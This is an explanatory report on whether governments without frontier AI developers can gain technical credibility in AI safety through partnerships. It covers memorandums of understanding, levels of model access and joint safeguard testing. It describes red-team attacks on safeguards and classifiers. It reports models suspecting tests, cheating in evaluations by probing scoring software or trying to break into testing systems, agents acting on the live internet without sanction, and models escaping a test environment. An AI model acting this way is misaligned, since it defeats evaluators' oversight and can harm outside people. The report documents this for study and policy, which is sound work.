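# Can governments that do not build frontier AI models gain technical credibility in AI safety by partnering with developers?

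## What is technical credibility, and which governments lack frontier models?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a business trip, whereas older systems did one job each. The few companies that train frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called developers. Most countries have no developer, but their hospitals, banks and citizens still use the models, and their officials have to judge how dangerous the models are. Many governments have therefore signed agreements with developers to get information, early access and joint research. It is still unclear whether these agreements can give a government technical credibility, meaning that other people have good reason to rely on its technical judgements.

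In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, 28 countries and the European Union described frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. This definition is relative, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is, even though the model itself has not changed.

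An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists several evaluation methods: automated tests of capability, red-teaming (in which experts try to make a model misbehave), studies of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and tests of models that act with some autonomy.

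Pre-deployment access is permission to run such tests before the developer releases the model. The timing matters because the developer can still fix a fault, or hold the model back, before outsiders can exploit it. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, gave much the same reason in a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

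### How safety institutes arose

A safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. The UK founded the first, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It grew out of a taskforce. In a progress report by AISI (2024), the institute's chair recalled that the responsible department had only one AI researcher in June 2023. About a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. According to Kore and Dhawan, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, secured promises from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to give access to their models before release.

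Sunak's government launched the institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of an international summit at Bletchley Park. That day the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten companies to discuss testing. China had joined the summit's wider declaration but is not listed among the participants in this session. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement on rigorous assessment of new models before and after release, and on public investment in the capacity to carry it out. Each government also recognised a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in its own country. Governments of countries where people only use the models remained responsible for protecting their citizens, and could hope to receive test results where the testing country could share them safely. Almost every government outside the United States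 was in this second group from the start.

At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from the US, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Ten countries and the EU also said in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) that they wanted an international network of public bodies working on AI safety science.

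The network began in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates it. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guidance covers topics such as how to choose the right test for the question and how to get a model to show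 the full extent of its abilities.

National institutes changed their names too. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The British institute was also renamed, and Kore and Dhawan report that ministers excluded bias and freedom of speech from its remit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts of mandate in 15 months. A public evaluator may be independent of the companies it tests, but a minister can still change what it is allowed to examine.

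### Capability, independence, credibility and authority

Discussions of safety institutes often run together four properties that can come apart.

Technical capability is the ability to design a test, run it properly and read the result correctly. It requires skilled staff, computing power and access to the model. It also has to be kept up, because methods that worked on one generation of models may not work on the next. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the models AISI tests may exceed its testers on some of the abilities being tested.

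An evaluator is independent when it does not rely on the developer it tests for funding, staff or decisions about what to publish. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) likens developers that evaluate their own models to companies that audit their own accounts, and argues that credible evaluation requires visible independence. Public money helps, and in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers saw a key role for the state in providing evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". But a developer can have power over an evaluator it does not pay. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or commissions them, so the practice depends on the goodwill of a few firms. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed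 to embedding independent evaluators in their labs with employee-like privileges. By November, there was already tension over what those evaluators could publish.

These two properties are in tension. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that rigorous verification needs deep, secure access to information that developers do not make public. A body without legal powers can get that information only from the developer, so it becomes a more capable evaluator by relying more on the company it is supposed to judge. How serious this is probably depends on the terms of access and on whether anyone could compel access if the company refused.

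A body has technical credibility when the people who rely on it have good reason to do so, which depends on its capability and independence. Neither reputation nor good work is enough alone, since a famous institute can be mistaken and outsiders may have no grounds to believe excellent work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, similarly argues that the legitimacy of risk models that governments might use to set thresholds depends on both technical soundness and whether people see the process as independent and open to challenge. Another caveat from the workshop was that the same organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. A safety institute that helps a company strengthen its safeguards and then reports on how strong they are comes fairly close to doing this.

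Authority is the recognised power to require something of a developer, which is different from knowing what to require. The European AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, has this power, but AISI does not. The UK government wrote in AISI's founding paper that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. A regulator can also have authority without the knowledge to use it well. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* notes that regulators can mandate an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design one.

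Developers are the easiest audience to convince, because they can check a finding for themselves. If an evaluator gives a company a working method of getting round a safeguard, the company can simply try it. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that industry was using the findings to strengthen its safeguards (speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Most other governments cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model, so they have to rely on the evaluator's methods and record. This is one reason the network is interested in making results comparable.

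A country's own agencies and parliament need a judgement they can use. Lloyd named the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre among the bodies with which AISI shares evidence on the most serious risks. Members of Parliament have questioned the institute about its mandate and independence. The public has the least information, because evaluators withhold some findings that would be dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon. According to AISI's summary, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive data and the details of successful attacks. Citizens cannot check what is withheld, so they have to judge whether to trust the evaluator.

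### Governments without a frontier developer

No government builds frontier models itself. The important difference is whether a government has legal power over a developer, and the United States has that power over most of the companies concerned. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. NDTV Profit's October article *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the administration later told Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior US official justified the second measure by saying "they're American companies". China is the other country where developers build the most capable models.

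Writers on AI governance call much of the rest of the world "middle powers", a term from international relations whose meaning scholars still dispute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. That leverage comes from its market, regional influence or regulatory activity. Because it hosts no frontier developer, it cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model. Schwab and colleagues set aside an earlier usage, which covered only the most advanced economies outside the US and China, because it would leave out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules in their sample. The sample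 also includes Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the European Union. All of these jurisdictions have to govern models from companies that they "cannot license or tax".

Schwab and colleagues decided which countries host a frontier developer by using the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. This makes France and Canada boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold on 30 July 2026. The threshold is convenient but rather blunt, because it measures the computation used to train a model and not what the model can do. An efficient developer could build a model as capable as frontier models while staying below it. Mistral also took part in the Bletchley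 session on testing alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The exact threshold makes only a limited difference to officials in Paris or Ottawa, because legal power over Mistral or Cohere doesn't give them access to an unreleased model in California.

The UK is harder to place because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. The Sunak government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed Google DeepMind, alongside the US and Singapore, among those that had agreed to partner with the institute. In October 2026, The Indian Express described Britain as "not home to any major AI developers", and Schwab and colleagues place it among the middle powers.

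That seems right about access. British law does apply to an employer in London, and having so many specialists in one city gives Britain an advantage over Australia or Japan. But when Narayan announced in October 2026 that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, he also said that Britain had been working closely with the US government to keep that access. The UK has also spent heavily on expertise, and NDTV Profit calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Because Britain has invested so much in technical skill but has weak legal power over developers, it is the most informative case of what partnership can achieve.

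### Four tests of a partnership

A signed agreement is poor evidence of credibility, because the developer or the government may have signed it for publicity. The answers to four questions are better evidence.

One test of a public evaluator's technical credibility is whether it can find something the developer did not know. Developers test their own models extensively and know them better than anyone. An evaluator that only confirms the company's results gives the government a second opinion of uncertain value. A new finding is much stronger evidence of the evaluator's capability, particularly if the developer then changes the model because of it.

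An evaluator's technical credibility depends partly on whether it can publish findings the developer dislikes, because outsiders cannot distinguish an evaluator that found nothing from one that found something and kept quiet. The terms on publication are therefore worth reading closely, and a published report that the developer disliked is better evidence of independence than any general assurance.

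Technical credibility depends partly on whether a government body keeps its access to models when that access is inconvenient to others. A developer may find it inconvenient as a release date approaches, or the developer's home government may have its own view of who should see a model first. A body that cannot work without access that another party may withdraw depends on that party, however friendly their relations. When reporters asked Narayan how durable Britain's access was, he conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

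Someone must be able to act on an evaluator's findings, but it need not be the evaluator. A regulator could order a change, a ministry could refuse to buy the model, or the developer could agree to fix the fault. Schwab and colleagues found that middle powers have mostly built bodies that measure models but have no power over the companies that make them. In those countries, an institute can discover a serious fault, publish it and keep its access, and the developer can still release the model unchanged.

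## What do agreements with developers let public evaluators see and do?

What a developer shows a safety institute limits the faults the institute can find and report. Several governments have set out their dealings with developers in memorandums of understanding (MOUs), signed statements of intent that normally have no legal force. The UK has published three MOUs in full, and Australia has published one. The United States has described its agreements in announcements without publishing the text, and AISI has done the same with two of its own.

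### The British agreements

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed the first memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025. Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns public services. The two sides planned to explore how AI could help people find government information online, and also listed interests in scientific research, start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. Only one bullet point mentions AISI. In it, DSIT and Anthropic agreed to continue a research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum has no terms on access to models, publication of results or duration. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic presented the project as building on the memorandum.

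OpenAI's agreement followed in July 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is also largely about adoption and infrastructure. It covers possible uses of AI in justice, defence and education, and OpenAI's possible participation in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. On safety, the parties made one firm commitment, to work together on understanding and reducing the risks of advanced models. The memorandum says this work "may include" an expanded partnership with AISI, a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards. OpenAI could decline all of these and still be acting within the memorandum.

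DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) is the most specific of the three. In it, Google DeepMind agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also agreed to exchange information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks, and to help the government find and fix weaknesses in national cyber defences. The agreement runs for 36 months, so it should last until about December 2028.

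The parties did not define "priority technical access" in the memorandum. They did not specify whose requests AISI's would come before, whether access would begin before release, or whether it would extend to models without safeguards. In the same document, Google DeepMind offers British scientists "priority access" to research tools such as its weather model, so "priority" may mean little more than getting access sooner than others. The memorandum names the other party as Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so the UK's clearest written assurance of access to a model comes from an American company.

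This memorandum also has commercial parts. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud would explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and Google DeepMind would try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The parties said that taking part would neither help nor harm the company in competitions for public contracts, and that they did not intend to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest over future purchases. The two earlier memorandums have only a short sentence on procurement. Such wording may not be enough to prevent a conflict of interest.

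On the same day, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a second agreement, which covers research only. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* listed shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated collaboration between the two teams. The company's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), also listed access to its proprietary models. Both announcements included two initial research topics, AI's effect on the economy and ways of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company's announcement added a third, models that follow instructions correctly but behave in ways that harm a user's wellbeing.

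This research agreement is the only British one with an announced term on joint publications. A joint paper needs the consent of both sides, so this term does not give AISI the right to publish a finding that Google DeepMind dislikes, and neither announcement mentions such a right. Isaac and Larter wrote that the company had worked with AISI on testing since November 2023, so two years of testing preceded both memoranda.

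In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft in a few sentences, without giving terms. According to AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the partnership covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and how conversational systems deal with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced agreements with both the American and British institutes, also mentioned collaborative work to test the company's frontier models. But the part about AISI describes research on methods, and it is not clear whether AISI will see Microsoft's models before release.

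### Australia's agreement with Anthropic

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, signed on 1 April 2026, has two clauses on safety (Australian Government, 2026). One provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, so that both sides share an understanding of new capabilities and risks. In the other, Anthropic undertakes to explore a larger presence in Australia and work with its universities, including on safety research. The memorandum does not mention evaluations, or access to models before or after release.

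Anthropic described the agreement more generously in its announcement. It wrote that it would share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. It added that the arrangement mirrored those it had with institutes in the US, the UK and Japan, where early access had helped governments form an independent view. The signed text does not promise Australia early access, and Anthropic did not explicitly say that Australia had obtained it, though a reader could easily conclude so from the comparison.

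The difference matters little in law, because the memorandum is a statement of intent and neither it nor the press release is legally binding. It matters more for what Australian officials can reasonably expect. They can point to the announcement if joint evaluations never happen, but it gives no detail on which models the evaluations would cover, when they would start or who would design them. The parties left room for separate arrangements on particular subjects, so more detailed terms may already exist or may follow.

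The rest of the memorandum deals with the economy. Anthropic agreed to study AI's effects on sectors such as agriculture, healthcare and natural resources, using its Economic Index, a body of data on how people use its models. It also agreed to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres, and to look for ways to support the public service's AI plan. On the day of signing, the company separately announced AUD$3 million in credits for four Australian research institutions to use its Claude models.

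The Australian disclaimer is wider than the British ones because it rules out preferential treatment in regulatory decisions as well as in procurement and grants. A government that may later have to regulate a company has good reason to put that in writing while they are on good terms.

### The American agreements

The US institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. None of the published British or Australian texts makes as clear a promise about timing. The companies and the institute would also study how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements,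 working closely with its British counterpart.

The institute had become CAISI by May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more practical detail than the 2024 announcement. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Officials from other parts of government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

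Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 partnerships to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which brought all five major American developers into voluntary testing before release. The stated purpose of the partnerships also changed. In 2024 NIST wrote mainly about safety research, but in 2026 it put national security first and added the aim of clearly understanding international competition in AI. The 2026 announcement does not mention the British institute. The two bodies may still be working together, but a British official could not rely on the announcement as evidence that CAISI would share its results.

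The American agreements have also become harder for outsiders to follow. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had taken down its announcement of the May agreements within a week, without explanation, though NIST's website has its own account of them. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had not released it. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre, renamed again, had stopped publishing its research by November, and members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

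### What the terms cover and what they leave out

The table compares the agreements. A dash means that the published text or announcement has no term on the matter.

| Agreement | Model access | Information sharing | Joint research | Publication | Duration and legal effect | Commercial or public-service terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 (full text) | — | Economic Index data | With AISI, on capabilities and security risks | — | No duration; not binding | AI for public services, start-ups, supply chain |
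| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 (full text) | — | "May include" a new programme with AISI | "May include" safety research | — | No duration; not binding | AI in government and business, data centres |
| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 (full text) | "Priority technical access" for AISI | AI progress, economic effects, security risks | Safety, security and societal resilience | — | 36 months; not binding | Gemini for government and schools, science tools |
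| AISI–Google DeepMind research, December 2025 (announcements) | Proprietary models, in the company's account only | Data and ideas | Written reasoning, the economy, users' wellbeing | Joint publications | — | — |
| AISI–Microsoft, May 2026 (announcements) | Testing of frontier models, in the company's account only | — | Evaluation methods, safeguards, sensitive conversations | Microsoft to share what it learns | — | — |
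| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 (full text) | — | "Technical exchanges", Economic Index | With Australian institutions, to be explored | — | No duration; no legal effect | Data centres, energy, start-ups, public service |
| US–OpenAI and US–Anthropic, August 2024 (announcement) | Major new models before and after release | Feedback from the institute on safety | Evaluation and reduction of risks | — | Voluntary; no duration given | — |
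| US–Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 (announcement) | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Supported, without detail | Targeted research on AI security | — | Voluntary; no duration given | — |

The publication column is the emptiest. None of the four full texts has a rule on who may publish evaluation results or whether the developer can ask for changes first. Nor do they specify how many days a tester gets, which version of a model it receives, or what happens if the company turns down a request. The public therefore cannot tell from these documents whether an institute may publish findings that a developer dislikes.

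The working rules are probably in separate agreements. The three British memorandums do not affect any binding agreements between the parties, and the OpenAI text refers to a partnership with AISI that already existed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also described tests under the company's separate agreements with each institute. One would expect those agreements to cover confidentiality, notice before a release and rights over publication. A developer has good reasons to keep some of this private, such as the security of its testing systems, but it is harder to see why a clause on who controls publication would need to be secret.

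The published memorandums also contain no remedy for a government that loses access. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers in September 2026, as The Indian Express reported, neither company's memorandum contained a term the UK could invoke.

### Levels of access to a model

An evaluator's access can range from having a customer account to working inside the company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what an evaluator may do with a model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. The paper uses three established labels for access to the model itself. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings or some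 ability to alter them, and white-box access gives full ability to do both.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to send the system ordinary queries, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system and a tester can collect them without knowing how it works inside. A dangerous answer shows that a model can produce one, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence, because the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the reply, the tester may have asked badly, or the model may lack the ability. An evaluator restricted to the public product also faces limits on use, and any problem it finds has already reached customers.

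Testers can also miss a rare dangerous answer by chance. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but if 100,000 people ask the same question, about ten will get the dangerous answer. Some developers can supply log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each successive piece of text. A tester can use them to estimate the probability of a particular answer even if it never appears in the sample. Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access and expect it to make estimates more accurate, although it helps only with answers the tester has thought to look for.

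A developer can also provide a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, called a helpful-only model, or switch off the filters around the normal one. If the helpful-only version fails at a task too, the evaluator has better grounds for thinking that the model lacks the skill rather than just refusing. If it succeeds, the government knows what a criminal could obtain by defeating the safeguards. But the evaluator still does not know how difficult that would be, so the result is not an estimate of the danger from the product on sale.

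To judge that difficulty, an evaluator has to test the safeguards, and it can test them far better if it knows how they work, including what the filters detect, the confidence threshold for blocking, and which requests the company's policy forbids. A tester with this knowledge can go straight to the likely weak points. If a long search then finds nothing, that is fairly strong evidence that the safeguards are good. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but it is poor evidence that an outsider without the same knowledge would have found it.

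Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of this text, called the chain of thought, from ordinary users. An evaluator who can read it may see that a model understood a task and chose not to do it, or that it suspected it was being tested. Models that suspect a test are a growing problem for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reading the chain of thought cannot settle whether a model suspected a test. Suspicious reasoning is worth investigating, but its absence is only mildly reassuring because the text may leave out things that influenced the model's answer.

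Fine-tuning is extra training on a relatively small set of examples. An evaluator that can fine-tune a model on its own data may bring out abilities that no prompt would reveal, and so get a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. Fine-tuning is most informative when attackers could do it too, either because customers can fine-tune the model or because the developer has published it for anyone to download. But training can also add abilities, so the evaluator has to work out whether the model already had the abilities it shows after fine-tuning.

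The deepest form of access is to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. This white-box access lets an evaluator examine the values the model computes on the way to an answer and calculate which small internal changes would alter the output. It can then mount stronger attacks and search for internal signs of behaviour such as lying. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which these methods exposed dangerous capabilities that tests using only inputs and outputs had missed. Passing these tests does not prove a model safe, since nobody can yet predict all of a model's behaviour from its internals. The developer can let the evaluator run white-box tests through a restricted connection or on the company's premises, without giving it a copy of the weights.

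Even complete access to a model's weights leaves out much of what a government would want to know. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to a developer's code, data, documentation, deployment plans and internal test results. An evaluator with this material can check the company's claims against internal records and design new tests for whatever the company overlooked. But the evaluator still depends on the company to hand over the right material, and often cannot verify it. The weakest form of disclosure is an assurance without supporting evidence. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This statement had some value, because OpenAI would have had to lie outright to mislead METR, but it did not show how strong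 the internal evidence was.

The time evaluators have with a model also limits what they can find. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluator may report on a version that nobody will use.

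Developers have some good reasons to hold back the deeper levels of access. A tester with log-probabilities may work out parts of a model's design, and a leaked account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers. The company's engineers also have to spend time setting up and supervising access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, vetted staff and secure reading rooms. They suggest matching the depth of access to the stakes. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access with full information would suit a model whose release depended on the result.

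The published memorandums contain no such scale. "Priority technical access" could mean any of these levels, and "technical exchanges" need not involve a model.

### Deep access in practice

The best public evidence of what an institute can obtain comes from the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published in September 2025 of their work with AISI and CAISI on the companies' safeguards. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had provided in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that were not public, and referred readers to the companies' accounts for further details.

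AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI prototypes of safeguards, helpful-only versions of models and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. OpenAI switched off selected protections so that AISI could test the others separately, and it stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. AISI could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse, which helped testers see why a monitor had missed something.

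The two teams met about once a week. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. OpenAI built special configurations for the testers in response to what they had found. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes, and others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to give its filters new training.

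By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system of safeguards was substantially stronger. A universal attack now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would trigger so many warnings that the company would probably notice and ban them. This finding is useful because it describes what an attacker would have to do and risk, but it is OpenAI's account of AISI's opinion. OpenAI acknowledged that AISI had worked under conditions no real attacker would have, and that some of the failures it found would be much harder for others to reach.

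CAISI's staff had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, learned how the system was built, and attacked the product after its release. They found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. After further analysis, they built a complete attack that worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems that the agent could use in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. With only a few days to work, the same team might well have concluded that the vulnerabilities were useless.

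Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and let them test the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 before release. It also gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, the design of the safeguards, records of known vulnerabilities and detailed rules on prohibited content. Testers could see the classifiers' scores directly, so they could tell how close a failed attempt had come to succeeding. During critical phases the teams were in contact every day. Anthropic patched several of the weaknesses that the testers reported. It restructured its safeguards in response to one attack, because a patch for that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones.

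By the levels above, the institutes' access was deepest for testing safeguards. They learned a great deal about the safeguards and could compare protected and unprotected models, but neither company reported giving them weights, a view of the main model's internal activity, or the chance to fine-tune it. AISI was therefore well placed to judge whether a determined person could get past OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. The same access would have been less useful for finding a hidden tendency that a model did not reveal in its answers.

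Work on safeguards lasted months, but AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as these accounts appeared. A filter can stay in service across several models, which gives outsiders time to learn its weaknesses, but the release date limits their time with each new model. An institute may therefore know a company's safeguards well but have only a first impression of the model itself.

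The accounts are obviously biased, since the companies wrote them and every example they chose ends with a weakness found and an improvement made or under way. The companies mentioned no request they had refused and no finding they had disputed. But the public institutes endorsed the accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributed concrete security improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations in partnership with AISI. The technical detail also makes it hard to dismiss the work as publicity.

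The published memorandums cover almost none of this access. AISI started working on OpenAI's safeguards two months before DSIT and OpenAI signed their memorandum, which doesn't mention helpful-only models, internal policies or disabled protections. Anthropic's memorandum has one bullet point on research, yet the company gave AISI some of the deepest access on record. Either company could have given AISI much less access without breaking a published term.

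## How does safety expertise move between developers and public bodies?

Much of the skill of testing AI models is tacit, and people learn it by doing the work or by working beside someone who has done it. Two teams with the same access to a model can therefore reach different conclusions about it. Developers have had the most practice. A government can read the published methods, but these leave out many of the judgements that a result depends on.

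### Why reading papers is not enough

Evaluators have to judge how hard to push a model to show its full ability, which they call elicitation. Part of that judgement is deciding how many tokens (small pieces of text) to allow an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the longest cyber tasks, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the latest models could complete at least 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A tester who set a lower limit would have wrongly concluded that no model could complete the attack.

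Publication has made some of this knowledge explicit, since anyone can now copy AISI's token budget. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a limit that suits this year's models may be too low for the next ones. Someone still has to judge when a score has stopped rising, and AISI is working on a rule for that.

A low score can also mean that the test went wrong. In the case study behind AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers ran nine models from two developers on 71 hacking exercises, ten times each, and kept all 6,390 transcripts, which are logs of what each model wrote and did. The scores looked sensible, with newer models solving more of the exercises. But when the researchers read some of the failed attempts, they noticed that one model tended to refuse. About 30% of its transcripts were extremely long, and nearly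 every message in them was an apology for being unable to comply. The model typically entered its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, so the software counted them as wrong answers. A government that saw only the pass rate would have concluded that the model couldn't solve those exercises, when it had refused to try.

High scores can also mislead. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model analysed sometimes tried forbidden shortcuts, such as searching the internet for a solution or probing the scoring software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one exercise, which was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Asking models whether they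 had cheated was unreliable, so AISI uses another model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff read transcripts before it publishes a capability result.

Building a safe environment for these tests is also difficult. In July 2026 AISI gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the test would match what a capable attacker could do. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), 122 attempts at two challenges produced 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, and some of this activity was directed at real people and organisations. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 28 July.

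Developers have had similar accidents. According to an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library that AI developers use. The companies have no finished method to share with public bodies, at least for this part of the work.

### Hiring and secondments

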